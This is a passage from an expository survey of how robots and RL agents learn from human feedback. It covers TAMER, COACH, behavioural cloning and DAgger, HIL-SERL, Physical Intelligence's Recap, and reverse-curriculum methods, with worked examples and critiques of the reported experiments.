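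Later work often assumed that feedback comes 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after the action it refers to, the range given in the University of Texas at Austin's course slides on TAMER. If a robot chooses an action every 33 milliseconds, the credit from each press is then spread over about 18 actions.

The right window also depends on what the trainer is waiting to see. In the Atari game Bowling, people tended to wait until the pins had fallen, two to four seconds after the throw, so Warnell and colleagues extended the window to four seconds. When they tried a distribution from the earlier work that favoured short delays, agents learned less well because too little of the feedback was credited to the throw.

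### Deep TAMER

The original TAMER used a linear model and features chosen by its designers. Deep TAMER replaces the linear model with a neural network that works from the game screen. Its input is two images of 160 by 160 pixels, or 51,200 numbers, far too many to learn about from the thousand or so button presses in a training session. So before the session, the researchers trained part of the network to compress screens into 100 numbers from which another network could reconstruct them. This needed only recordings of random play. The trainer's feedback then adjusted only the small remaining part.

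The algorithm also reused feedback. It stored every press with the actions that might have prompted it, and kept training on the stored feedback between presses. Trainers gave feedback about once every 25 steps, while the algorithm did this training every 10 steps.

Nine people each played two games of Bowling, practised training for 10 minutes, and then trained a new agent for 15 minutes. After seven minutes, the agents' average score passed the trainers' average, and after 15 it passed a professional game tester's average. Six of the nine people trained an agent that played better than they did. The original TAMER learned nothing useful from the same screens, and neither did two standard deep reinforcement-learning algorithms in the same time. Other researchers' algorithms had scored 35 to 70 out of 270 after days of training.

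Warnell and colleagues say the method takes "just a few thousand time steps", but 15 minutes at their stated 20 steps a second is 18,000. That is still more than 500 times fewer than 10 million. More importantly, they tested only one game, which suits coaching unusually well because each throw involves a few decisions and the trainer can count the fallen pins a few seconds later. A game in which an early mistake becomes visible only minutes later would be a much harder test.

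### Feedback depends on what the learner usually does

Knox and Stone suspected that trainers raise their standards as the agent improves. TAMER can adapt by continuing to adjust its predictions, but it still treats each press as a judgment of the action alone, regardless of how the agent usually behaves. MacGlashan and colleagues tested whether people really judge actions that way.

In one experiment, people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, were asked to teach a virtual dog to walk to a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green ones. Each person was told that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at this, and was shown examples. A bad dog walked straight through the green squares, an alright dog avoided them but took a detour, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route. After every step, the person moved a slider between −50 and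 50, with praise and treats at one end, and scolding and a mild electric shock at the other.

The dogs weren't learning. In the first two rounds, each dog behaved as its label suggested, and in the third, they all took the "alright" route. The researchers compared the feedback for the first step of the third round, which was the same step from the same square for every dog.

| Dog's earlier behaviour | Mean feedback | Median feedback |
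|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People tended to praise the step if it was an improvement and punish it if it wasn't. The difference between the bad dog and each of the others was statistically significant, but the difference between the alright and good dogs wasn't. Answers varied a lot within each group, with standard deviations of more than 20 points.

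Earlier researchers had noticed that trainers give less feedback as training goes on, but this could be because they get tired. Tiredness can't explain why trainers in one group praised the same step that trainers in another group punished.

The result is awkward for any method that assumes an action has a fixed merit. Another example is policy shaping, which Griffith and colleagues published in 2013. It treats each press as uncertain evidence about whether an action is right. If the trainer judges correctly with probability $C$, and an action has received $\Delta$ more approvals than disapprovals, then, as Zhang and colleagues give the formula, the probability that the action is good is

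$$P = \frac{C^{\Delta}}{C^{\Delta} + (1-C)^{\Delta}}$$

With $C = 0.8$, $P$ is 0.8 after one net approval and 0.94 after two. The agent multiplies $P$ by the probability it would give the action from its own experience, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Policy shaping can therefore combine a trainer's feedback with an ordinary reward, and it explicitly allows for the trainer's mistakes. But if a trainer approves of the detour twice while the dog is bad, and disapproves of it twice once the dog has learned better, $\Delta$ returns to zero and $P$ to 0.5. The algorithm then loses what it learned about the detour, even though the trainer made no mistakes.

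### COACH

MacGlashan and colleagues proposed interpreting feedback as an action's advantage, which is how much better the action is than what the agent would do on average. Their algorithm is COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans).

Suppose an agent can choose between three actions with values of 0, 5 and 10, and already behaves well everywhere else. At first it almost always takes the worst action, so the state's value is about 0 and the middle action has an advantage of $5 - 0 = +5$. Once it almost always takes the best action, the state's value is about 10 and the middle action's advantage is $5 - 10 = -5$. A trainer whose feedback matches the advantage will therefore praise the middle action at first and punish it later. The best action's advantage falls from about +10 to almost zero, so the trainer can stop praising it once the agent has learned it.

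The virtual-dog experiment fits this account only roughly. An alright dog that takes its usual route is following its policy, so its step has an advantage of zero, but people gave it feedback averaging −18.3. They may have been comparing its route partly with the one they wanted, or punishing it for failing to improve. The experiment is good evidence that feedback depends on the learner's policy, but weaker evidence that feedback equals the advantage.

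COACH adapts an existing family of algorithms, called actor-critic methods. The actor is the policy. The critic is a second model that estimates how much better or worse each action turned out than expected, and this estimate tells the algorithm which way to adjust the policy. In COACH, the trainer replaces the critic. After feedback $f$ on action $a$ in state $s$, the algorithm changes the policy's parameters $\theta$ by

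$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, f\, \frac{\nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(s,a)}{\pi_\theta(s,a)}$$

Here $\pi_\theta(s,a)$ is the probability that the policy chooses $a$, $\nabla_\theta$ gives the direction to change the parameters to raise that probability, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the change. Dividing by the probability keeps actions from getting a larger total adjustment just because the agent takes them more often.

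For example, take a policy with two possible actions and one parameter, where the probability of the first action is $1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. At $\theta = 0$, each action has a probability of 0.5, and the fraction in the formula also equals 0.5. With $\alpha = 0.5$, feedback of +1 for the first action raises $\theta$ to 0.25 and the action's probability to 0.56. Feedback of +4 would raise the probability to 0.73, and −1 would lower it to 0.44. Positive feedback always makes the action more likely, no matter how much the action has already received.

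If the feedback equals the advantage, this rule follows the policy gradient, and MacGlashan and colleagues show that it converges to a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve. In practice, the trainer can't see the policy and has to estimate it by watching the agent.

COACH deals with delay in two ways. It applies feedback to the action from a fixed number of steps earlier, and it keeps an eligibility trace, a fading record of recent actions:

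$$e \leftarrow \lambda e + \frac{\nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(s,a)}{\pi_\theta(s,a)}, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha f e$$

The number $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the record fades. COACH can keep several traces at once and let the trainer choose between them.

### Five behaviours on a TurtleBot

MacGlashan and colleagues tried COACH on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. Every 33 milliseconds, the robot moved forward or backward, turned left or right, or did nothing. The trainer used a Nintendo Wii controller to give feedback of +1, −1 or +4.

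The first two used a trace with $\lambda = 0.95$, in which an action from one second earlier counts about a fifth as much as the latest one. Feedback of +4 used $\lambda = 0.9999$, in which an action from two minutes earlier still counts about 70 percent as much. The +4 button therefore rewarded almost everything the robot had done during the lesson, including its mistakes, so it made sense to press it only after a good run.

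The robot learned five behaviours:

- In push–pull, it approached a pink ball that was far away and backed off from one that was near.
- In hide, it backed away from a near ball and turned away from a far one.
- In ball following, it drove to the ball.
- In alternate, it went back and forth between the ball and a cylinder with an orange top.
- In cylinder navigation, it drove to the cylinder.

Each behaviour took less than two minutes to teach, including checking that it worked. The trainer taught the alternate behaviour in parts. The robot first learned to approach the ball and turn away once it was close, then learned the same for the cylinder. With both objects in the room, it travelled between them.

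To teach cylinder navigation, the trainer used lure training, a method from animal training. The robot first learned to follow the ball. The trainer then used the ball to lead the robot to the cylinder and pressed +4, which strengthened the whole sequence of turning towards the cylinder, approaching and stopping. Afterwards the robot went to the cylinder without the ball.

The same trainer also taught the robot with TAMER. The robot learned push–pull, hide and ball following but failed at the lure and alternating. The failure with the lure was predictable, since TAMER has no way to reward a long sequence of actions. The robot failed at alternating because, after learning about the cylinder, it forgot some of what it had learned about the ball and drifted off course.

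MacGlashan and colleagues built a simpler case to show why. The robot had to stay still whenever it saw the ball and move forward if it saw only the cylinder. They taught it to stay with a rapid burst of rewards, which TAMER summed into one large number. Then they taught it to move forward for the cylinder alone. When they showed it both objects, it correctly stayed. But after they rewarded it once for staying, it moved forward.

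Suppose that, with both objects in view, TAMER predicted feedback of 5 for staying and 3 for moving forward. If the robot stays and the trainer gives a single reward of 1, TAMER lowers its prediction for staying towards 1. If that prediction falls below 3, the robot moves forward, even though the trainer meant to approve of staying. In COACH, the same reward would have made staying more likely.

The trainer was one of the paper's co-authors, who knew how both algorithms worked and gave praise in the way COACH was designed to use. The comparison is qualitative, with no other trainers and no success rates over repeated lessons. The researchers also designed the robot's visual features by hand, reducing the camera image to a coarse map of the ball's colour and the cylinder's, so the robot never had to work out which parts of the picture mattered. The map had three levels of sensitivity, which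 served as a rough measure of distance. The study is good evidence that a skilled trainer can use animal-training techniques on a robot, but it gives no reason to expect that a newcomer could do so in two minutes. The older TAMER experiments are better evidence about newcomers, because their trainers were ordinary people.

### COACH from pixels, and what the proofs assume

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019) did without hand-built features. Their Deep COACH agent learned tasks in Minecraft from screen pixels, with 10 to 15 minutes of live feedback. Like Deep TAMER, it used a network pretrained to compress images and trained repeatedly on stored feedback. Each stored item was a stretch of behaviour ending in a button press, so that an eligibility trace could spread the feedback over the preceding actions.

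In theory, COACH should choose its actions at random according to the policy's probabilities. Deep COACH always takes the most probable action instead, because random choice mixes the agent's actions so much that a trainer can't tell what it has learned. The researchers also had to lengthen the delay, from the fixed 0.2 seconds used on the TurtleBot to just over a second, which they found suited their game and their trainers.

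COACH's convergence depends on trainers giving the right kind of feedback. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, examined three kinds: the action's immediate reward, a score of 1 for the right action and 0 for any other, and the advantage. They found that the original algorithm can settle on a poor policy because it leaves out the discount factor, which amounts to setting $\gamma = 1$. In their example, going left returns about 14 if distant rewards count in full ($\gamma = 1$) and about 4 if only the next reward counts ($\gamma = 0$), while going right returns about 10 in both cases. Going right is better whenever $\gamma$ is below 0.6, but COACH would still go left.

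Their variant, E-COACH, multiplies feedback given $t$ steps into an episode by $\gamma^t$ and doesn't decay the trace. They prove that it converges for all three kinds of feedback. In a simulated 10-by-10 grid, it did well with each, while TAMER did badly with immediate rewards and had difficulty with advantages. They note that MacGlashan and colleagues had found TAMER doing well with advantages, so its performance with that kind of feedback is unsettled. They are not quite consistent about the original COACH. In the abstract they write that it can go wrong with all three kinds, but in the analysis they accept the earlier argument that it should converge with advantages.

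The proof for right-or-wrong feedback assumes that the feedback continues for ever, which limits how it applies to coaching. Under that assumption, always choosing the right action gives the highest possible total. The dog on its way to bed received this kind of feedback, but the session ended when it arrived, so pacing had the higher return. If the trainer kept giving +1 while the dog lay in bed, going there would have a return of 10, which is more than the return from pacing.

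### People as trainers

All the proofs assume that the trainer follows one scheme consistently, but real people don't. According to the research that Zhang and colleagues review, some mainly reward, some mainly punish and some do little of either, and experience of training pets affects the choice. Silence can also mean approval or disapproval. In one study, researchers told some trainers that the agent would take silence as approval and told others that the agent would take it as disapproval. This changed what the trainers meant by silence, and the agent did well only if it interpreted silence the same way.

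*A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports an experiment on when to ask for feedback. Participants did a task in virtual reality and could give feedback with two buttons. One group of 23 chose when to give it, and the system prompted another group of 21. Questionnaires measured how safe and in control participants felt, and how mentally demanding they found the session. The researchers excluded four of the original 48 participants because they never gave any feedback. The study recruited people at the research institute's own sites, where willingness to help is probably high, so a robot in an ordinary home would also have to cope with owners who give no feedback.

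Trainers may also struggle to see the effect of their feedback. COACH depends on their seeing it, because a trainer who misjudges the agent's current policy will praise and punish the wrong things. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) studies whether users can tell that their feedback has improved a policy, a question that had received much less attention than how agents learn from feedback. To keep the study manageable, the policies were trained in advance instead of retraining an agent live. This isolates people's ability to spot an improvement, but leaves out the confusion caused by an agent that changes while they are still judging it.

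*Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* reviews attempts to use brain activity as feedback instead of button presses. When someone sees an error, electrodes on the scalp can pick up a negative peak in voltage within about 80 to 300 milliseconds, followed by a positive one. This signal could arrive sooner than a button press and without any effort from the trainer. But it is hard to distinguish from other electrical activity, so a classifier has to detect it, and the classifier's mistakes become mistakes in the feedback.

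## Learning from demonstrations and corrections

A robot can learn from approval and disapproval whether its last action was good, but it still has to find the good action by itself. A person who demonstrates the task supplies that action. Researchers who favour demonstrations point out how much information even one contains. A choice between two clips carries about one bit. In *π*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) describe a robot with two six-jointed arms and two grippers that takes 50 commands a second. If a person steers it for 200 seconds, the recording contains 10,000 commands, or 140,000 numbers. Much of this is repetition because neighbouring commands are nearly identical, but the recording still carries far more than one bit.

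They also argue that practice on a physical robot is slow and risky, and that a robot that starts with random movements may gain nothing from it. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained robots on three tasks without any demonstrations or corrections, and the robots scored 0 percent on all three. A robot that has first copied a person already succeeds some of the time, so it has successes to build on through trial and error.

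Copying demonstrations is rarely enough on its own. In *π*0.6* (2025), its announcement of the work by Amin's team, the robotics company Physical Intelligence says that demonstrations easily get a robot to succeed half the time, but that getting it to succeed every time is very hard.

### Behavioural cloning and compounding error

Behavioural cloning turns each demonstration into a list of worked examples. Each example pairs a state $s_i$ with the action $a_i$ the person took there. Supervised learning then adjusts the policy's parameters $\theta$ to make those actions as probable as possible, by minimising

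$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)$$

Behavioral cloning, which trains a robot to copy recorded demonstrations, requires no reward and no practice. But the recordings cover only the states the demonstrator reached, and the robot's own actions determine what it sees next. If it puts the gripper slightly in the wrong place, its situation differs a little from anything in the recordings. There it is more likely to make a bigger mistake, which takes it even further from them. Researchers call this compounding error.

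*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) bounds how much worse a policy trained by imitation can perform than its demonstrator. Let $\varepsilon$ be the policy's average error rate on the states the demonstrator visits, $T$ the number of steps in the task, and 1 the penalty for each wrong step. The policy's total penalty exceeds the demonstrator's by at most $T^2\varepsilon$. With an error rate of 0.01 and 100 steps, this bound is $100^2 \times 0.01 = 100$, the penalty for getting every step wrong.

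This worst case occurs only if the robot never recovers from a mistake and makes its mistakes as early as possible. A policy that always gets the first step wrong but would get the other 99 right has an average error rate of 0.01 on the demonstrator's states, yet it loses all 100 steps. If mistakes are equally likely at every step and the robot never recovers, it loses about 37 steps on average, because 37 percent of attempts contain no mistake and the rest go wrong partway through. If it recovers from each mistake within a step, it loses only one step on average.

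### Correcting the learner where it goes wrong

DAgger, short for "Dataset Aggregation", collects examples in the states the learner itself reaches. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced it in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2011). It works as follows:

1. Train a policy by behavioural cloning.
2. Run the policy and record the states it reaches, including those it reaches by mistake.
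3. Ask the expert what they would have done in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to the existing examples, train on all of them, and repeat from step 2.

After enough rounds, the extra loss is at most about $uT\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is now the error rate in the states the learner itself visits. Here $u$ is the most loss that one wrong action can cause if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can always recover at once, $u = 1$ and the bound is $100 \times 0.01 = 1$ step. If the robot drops a glass on the first step, no later correction will help, so $u$ can be as large as 100 and the bound returns to 100 steps.

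Step 3 is awkward for a person, who has to say how they would have moved the arm in hundreds of recorded moments without being able to feel or see the result. HG-DAgger ("human-gated" DAgger), a 2018 version, lets the person watch the robot and take control when it does badly. The algorithm then copies what the person did. This is easier for the person, but it gives no examples for mistakes they didn't notice.

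Later theoretical results are more favourable to behavioural cloning. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, asked how many demonstrations a learner needs, instead of assuming an error rate per step. They found that, when a single deterministic rule governs every step, a learner trained with the loss above falls short of the demonstrator by an amount that grows in proportion to $T$, not $T^2$, because longer demonstrations also give more chances to detect a bad policy. The policy with evenly spread mistakes departs from the demonstrator in 63 percent of attempts, so the chance that it would agree with all of ten demonstrations is less than 1 in 20,000.

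They also prove that, without further assumptions about the kind of policy, correcting the learner can't improve on this. The $T^2\varepsilon$ bound is still correct for a given error rate, but it overestimates how many demonstrations a long task needs. The newer result assumes that the learner's network can represent the demonstrator's rule. This assumption fails when the demonstrator relies on touch, or on a view the robot's cameras don't have. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether corrections help on real robots.

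### Inferring the reward behind a demonstration

Demonstrations can also serve as evidence about the goal. Inverse reinforcement learning searches for a reward function under which the demonstrator's behaviour would be the best available, then trains the agent on that reward, so the agent can pursue the goal in situations nobody demonstrated. But many reward functions fit the same behaviour. If a person folds the shirt in the laundry example from the first section, rewards of 2 for a folded shirt and 1 for an unfolded one would explain it, and rewards of 200 and 1 would explain it equally well. Ng and Russell noted in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000) that a reward of 0 for everything would also fit, since every action would then be as good as any other. Researchers have to add an assumption to choose between reward functions. A common one is that people choose a behaviour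 exponentially more often as its reward increases, which has the same form as the Bradley-Terry formula. If people don't choose that way, the agent may learn the wrong goal.

### HIL-SERL

The robot system that Luo and colleagues built avoids this problem by getting its reward from examples of success. They call it HIL-SERL (Human-in-the-Loop Sample-Efficient Robotic Reinforcement Learning). Teaching a task takes four steps:

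1. An operator steers the robot by hand controller and collects about 200 examples of a completed task and 1,000 of an uncompleted one, which takes around five minutes. The researchers train a classifier to tell them apart from camera images. Its verdict is the reward: positive when the task is complete and zero otherwise.
2. The operator records 20 to 30 demonstrations.
3. The robot practises while the operator watches. If it gets stuck or heads for a state it can't recover from, the operator takes over for a moment, then lets it continue.
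4. Meanwhile, the learning algorithm updates the policy. Half of each batch of training data comes from demonstrations and corrections, and half from the practice sessions.

The algorithm is off-policy, so it can learn from actions its current policy didn't choose, including a person's. It adjusts its estimate of the action value $Q(s,a)$ towards $r + \gamma Q(s',a')$, where $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ is the action the policy would take there. It then shifts the policy towards actions with higher values. HG-DAgger trains the robot to copy corrections, whereas HIL-SERL treats a correction as one example of a route to the reward and leaves the robot free to find a better one. Discounting also encourages the robot to find a quicker route. With $\gamma = 0.97$, a reward of 1 counts for 0.54 if it is 20 steps away and 0.30 if it is 40 steps away.

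The researchers tried the system on tasks that included assembling parts of a computer, an IKEA shelf and a car dashboard. The robot also had to fit a timing belt over two pulleys, flip an object in a pan, and knock a block out of a Jenga tower with a whip. It succeeded in all 100 test attempts on each of the 12 tasks below.

| Task | Training (hours) | Success with imitation | Time with imitation | Time with HIL-SERL |
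|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert memory card | 1.5 | 29% | 8.3 s | 4.8 s |
| Fit solid-state drive | 1 | 79% | 6.7 s | 3.3 s |
| Pick up and insert USB plug | 2.5 | 26% | 13.4 s | 6.7 s |
| Clip cable | 1.25 | 95% | 7.2 s | 4.2 s |
| Shelf, first side panel | 2 | 77% | 6.5 s | 2.7 s |
| Shelf, second side panel | 1.75 | 79% | 5.0 s | 2.4 s |
| Shelf, top panel | 1 | 35% | 8.9 s | 2.4 s |
| Car dashboard | 2 | 41% | 20.3 s | 8.8 s |
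| Pass object between arms | 2.5 | 79% | 16.1 s | 13.6 s |
| Timing belt | 6 | 2% | 9.1 s | 7.2 s |
| Whip out Jenga block | 1.25 | 8% | – | – |
| Flip object in pan | 1 | 46% | 3.9 s | 3.8 s |

For the first ten tasks, "imitation" means HG-DAgger with the same number of practice episodes and a comparable amount of human correction. It averaged a 54.2 percent success rate on those tasks. Luo and colleagues report 49.7 percent for HG-DAgger "across all tasks", but that average includes the Jenga and pan tasks, for which they used plain behavioural cloning on 50 and 200 demonstrations because correcting such fast movements was impractical.

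This is strong evidence that reinforcement learning can achieve more with the same human effort, at least when used by the system's developers, who ran both sides of the comparison. A perfect score also leaves some uncertainty, since 100 successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3 percent.

To test how much the corrections mattered, the team also trained the robot without them, giving it 200 demonstrations instead of the usual 20 or so. Success fell to 48 percent on the memory card and 0 percent on the dashboard, but stayed at 100 percent for flipping the object. Imitation did no better on the flip with 200 demonstrations (46 percent) than with 20 (47 percent).

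HIL-SERL still needs a reward, so somebody has to define success and collect examples of it for every new task. This is practical when a camera can see the result, as with a memory card in its slot. It would be much harder for considerate driving, where no final image shows whether the driver behaved well. Even in assembly, the final image can fail to show how a part was fitted. *Res-HIL* (Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues, 2026) trained HIL-SERL to fit a lid into an opening one edge at a time, and it succeeded in 84 percent of attempts. The figure would have been 100 percent if the paper had also counted attempts that pushed the lid straight through, which could damage the parts.

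### Recap and π*0.6

Recap, short for "RL with Experience and Corrections via Advantage-conditioned Policies", applies the same combination to a much larger model. Physical Intelligence announced it in November 2025 and used it to train $\pi^*_{0.6}$, a vision-language-action model. Such a model is a neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and produces robot movements. Training has five steps:

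1. The team trains the model on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations of many tasks by many kinds of robot, then on demonstrations of the task they want it to learn.
2. The robot attempts the task. In some attempts, an expert takes control when it makes a mistake and shows it how to recover, which the company calls coaching. Afterwards, people label each attempt as a success or a failure.
3. A second network, the value function, learns to predict the return from each moment. The reward is −1 for each step before the last, then 0 for a success or a large penalty for a failure. In an attempt that will succeed, the value is therefore minus the number of steps remaining.
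4. The value function gives each action an advantage, and the program labels the action "positive" if this exceeds a threshold and "negative" if it doesn't. Corrections always get a positive label.
5. The model trains on all the actions, good and bad, with the label as part of its input. When the robot works on its own, the program always sets the label to positive.

The team can then repeat steps 2 to 5. To estimate the advantage in step 4, the program looks 50 steps ahead:

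$$A_t = (r_t + \dots + r_{t+49}) + V(s_{t+50}) - V(s_t)$$

Suppose the value function predicts that 400 steps remain, so the value is −400. Fifty steps later, it predicts that 320 remain. The advantage is $-50 - 320 + 400 = +30$, because the robot is 30 steps further ahead than predicted. If it instead predicts that 380 remain, the advantage is −30. COACH also learned from advantages, but relied on a trainer to judge them by eye. Here, people judge only the whole attempt, and the value function estimates which parts of it helped.

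The threshold determines how strict the labels are. In most tasks, the team set it so that about 40 percent of the actions from the robot's own attempts counted as positive. For folding T-shirts, which the robot already did reliably but slowly, they lowered the share to about 10 percent, so that only the actions making the fastest progress counted.

Amin and colleagues measured the success rate and throughput (successful completions per hour) and compared them with those of the same model after training on demonstrations alone.

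| Task | Attempts used for training | Change in throughput | Success and failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold T-shirts and shorts | 300 autonomous in each of two rounds | Up 50% | Success above 90% after the first round |
| Fold varied laundry, scored on button-up shirts | 450 autonomous, 287 with corrections | More than doubled | Failures about halved, success below 90% |
| Make a double espresso | 414 autonomous, 429 with corrections | More than doubled | Failures about halved, success above 90% |
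| Assemble, label and stack boxes | 600 autonomous and 360 with corrections in each of two rounds | Doubled after the second round, after an initial fall | About 90% for folding the box and for labelling it |

The company's announcement also claims that the espresso success rate more than doubled, which doesn't fit the paper. If failures halved and the success rate ended above 90 percent, the rate must have started at about 80 percent, so the paper's more modest claim is safer.

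The trained robots also ran for long stretches, including 13 hours of making espresso and more than two hours of folding unfamiliar laundry in a new home. These runs are good evidence of practical reliability. But the developer ran all the tests, and Amin and colleagues explain in the 2026 conference version that they tested each policy in the setting where they had collected its extra training data. The figures therefore show how much a robot can improve at a particular job in a familiar setting, not how well it would do that job elsewhere.

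They also don't clearly show how much the coaching contributed. T-shirt folding improved without it, so practice and success labels can be enough to improve a robot that starts out competent. The team reports in the 2026 version that training without the autonomous attempts did worse on this task. They add that the relative usefulness of corrections and practice varies by task and that using both generally worked best, but they don't give figures for the other tasks.

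In a further experiment, the robot had to fold a T-shirt with the collar facing up, starting from a position that often led it to fold the shirt wrongly. After two rounds of 600 attempts, it succeeded 97 percent of the time. The team present this as learning without corrections, but the appendix to the 2025 version lists 658 episodes with corrections for the same experiment. The result is good evidence that Recap can remove a specific fault, but it doesn't show whether practice alone would have been enough.

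Recap still takes a lot of human work. People label the outcomes, step in to correct mistakes and reset the scene between attempts. Each round of retraining also takes about 200 hours on an H100, a powerful AI processor.

### What remains hard about using corrections

Other laboratories have not always reproduced HIL-SERL's perfect scores. *ReF-HIL* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested it on five tasks with a single robot arm. HG-DAgger did better than HIL-SERL on all five, the reverse of the original comparison: 86.7 percent against 16.7 at pushing a T-shaped block into place, 38.3 against 6.7 at fitting a gear, 76.7 against 1.7 at unscrewing a bottle cap, and 5 against 0 at both inserting a plug and routing a two-branched cable. In the experiments by Iavorskaia and colleagues, HIL-SERL reached 100 and 94 percent on two versions of a peg-insertion task, but 0 percent on both versions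 of a cable task.

Both teams compared HIL-SERL with their own methods, which they had more reason to tune carefully. Iavorskaia's team also gave HIL-SERL only 45 minutes on the cable tasks, while the original tasks all took at least an hour. Even so, the results suggest that its success depends heavily on the task, the set-up and the time available.

Corrections are hard to learn from partly because they come after the mistake, so the learner has to work out which earlier actions prompted them, as with TAMER's button presses. Res-HIL subtracts 0.05, 0.03 and 0.018 from the rewards of the last three actions before the person took over, with the largest penalty on the latest action. These are small compared with the reward of 10 for success. The robot takes seven actions a second, so the penalties cover less than half a second. ReF-HIL lowers the estimated values of up to ten earlier actions,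 or one second of behaviour.

Some mistakes take much longer to show. Physical Intelligence gives the example of a robot that picks up the portafilter, the handled basket that holds the coffee, at a bad angle and then has trouble locking it into the machine. A penalty on the last second would apply to the attempt to insert it, not to the bad grasp. Recap's value function can identify the bad grasp, but only if it has learned that similar grasps tend to lead to failure.

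A successful rescue can mislead the learning algorithm too. If the operator always steps in and finishes the task, every mistake leads to a reward, and the algorithm assigns high values to states that the robot can't yet handle alone. Luo, Xu and colleagues warn operators against repeated long interventions that end in success, because the inflated values can make training unstable. They found that the robot improved faster when operators made brief, specific corrections and let it explore in between. In ReF-HIL, the operator can also mark a state as unrecoverable, so that the algorithm predicts no reward from it.

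It is also unclear how closely the robot should copy a correction. Res-HIL keeps a policy trained on 20 demonstrations fixed and learns a small adjustment to each of its actions:

$$a = a_{\text{base}} + a_{\text{adjustment}}$$

When a person takes over, the algorithm trains the adjustment to match the difference between the person's action and the fixed policy's. Copying people's actions was essential on the easier peg task, where the full method reached 100 percent in 8 minutes and a version without copying reached only 20 percent after 30. A version without penalties for the actions before a correction reached 92 percent in the same time.

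ReF-HIL's experiments suggest that copying people can hold a robot back later in training. On the cable task, Luo, Wang and colleagues compared their method with a version that kept penalising the robot for departing from an action learned from people. Both needed less help at first. After about 70 minutes, the version with the penalty succeeded 45 percent of the time, while their method succeeded 90 percent of the time. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the size of the gap is uncertain. A likely explanation is that copying helps the robot find actions that work early on, but later stops it from improving on them.

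Their compromise is to learn a region of actions close to those people took. The robot can choose freely within this region, and the algorithm pushes it back if it strays outside. This helped on four of the five tasks. In the gear-fitting task, removing the restriction raised the success rate from 95 to 100 percent, and the average attempt took about half as long. The researchers suggest that a human example may add little when a task needs only small adjustments, and may hold the robot back if people's corrections are inconsistent.

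Despite these problems, correcting a robot can be a better use of a person's time than recording more demonstrations. Iavorskaia and colleagues needed about an hour to record 100 demonstrations of their cable task. Res-HIL needs about 57 minutes of a person's time, 12 to record its 20 initial demonstrations at the same rate and 45 to supervise practice. With two cameras, Res-HIL succeeded in 88 percent of attempts, compared with 80 percent for a policy trained on the 100 demonstrations. With three cameras, the rates were 100 and 92 percent.

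This advantage may shrink as the robot improves. Amin and colleagues collected no corrections for folding T-shirts and shorts because the robot was approaching the expert's speed, which made it hard for the expert to correct.

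## Ordering the practice and talking the agent through it

Comparisons, approval and corrections all respond to something the agent has already tried, so an agent that never succeeds gives its teacher little useful behaviour to respond to. Researchers who favour coaching by curriculum argue that the teacher may then help more by choosing an easier exercise than by judging the failures more carefully.

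Suppose a combination lock opens after ten correct turns, with four possible settings for each turn. An agent that turns the dial at random opens it about once in $4^{10} = 1{,}048{,}576$ attempts. Every failed attempt leaves the lock closed, so a judge who doesn't know the combination can't tell which of two failures came closer. If someone makes the first eight turns correctly for the agent, it has two left and opens the lock about once in $4^2 = 16$ attempts.

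### Moving the start backwards

The teacher can do better still by making the first nine turns and leaving the last to the agent, which finds it after four attempts on average. Then the teacher makes only eight turns. The agent already knows the last one, so it has one new turn to discover, which again takes four attempts on average. Ten stages take about 40 attempts, while an agent that always starts from the beginning needs about a million to open the lock once. This assumes that the agent learns each turn from a single success and never forgets it. But even if it needed 100 successes at every stage, it would finish in about 4,000 attempts.

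Researchers call this a reverse curriculum. Narvekar, Peng and colleagues, in their survey *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2020), describe an early version by Asada and colleagues, "learning from easy missions", in which the agent started close to the goal and then progressively further away. Florensa and colleagues automated the process in *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning* (2017). Their method works roughly as follows:

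1. A person supplies a state in which the task is complete, such as a ring sitting on a peg.
2. The program makes short random movements from that state and records where they lead. These nearby states become the first starting points.
3. The agent practises from them with a plain reward for reaching the goal and nothing otherwise.
4. The program estimates the average return from each starting point and keeps those that fall between a lower and an upper limit.
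5. It makes random movements from the starting points it kept, which gives it new ones further out, and goes back to step 3.

With a reward of 1 for success, no discounting, and limits of 0.1 and 0.9, the program keeps the starting points from which the agent succeeds between 10 and 90 percent of the time. Below that range, the agent gets too little signal to learn from, and above it, the agent has little left to learn from that starting point.

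The method needs a way to put the agent in any chosen state, which is easy in many simulators but laborious with a physical robot. The random movements must also lead to states from which the agent can get back to the goal. That is reasonable for a ring and a peg, but random stirring cannot turn a scrambled egg back into a whole one. *Automated curriculum generation for Policy Gradients from Demonstrations* (2019) takes its starting points from demonstrations instead, much as Popov and colleagues started their Lego attempts along the path of a working controller. This avoids the need to work backwards from the goal, but only for tasks that somebody can already do.

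Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Parallelized Reverse Curriculum Generation*, describe another weakness. The starting points in any one round may be a biased sample, so the agent can become too specialised in them, or the expansion can slow down. To address this, they train several actor-critic pairs at once and periodically swap the critics between them, which they report improved both final performance and learning speed.

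### Choosing, ordering and transferring

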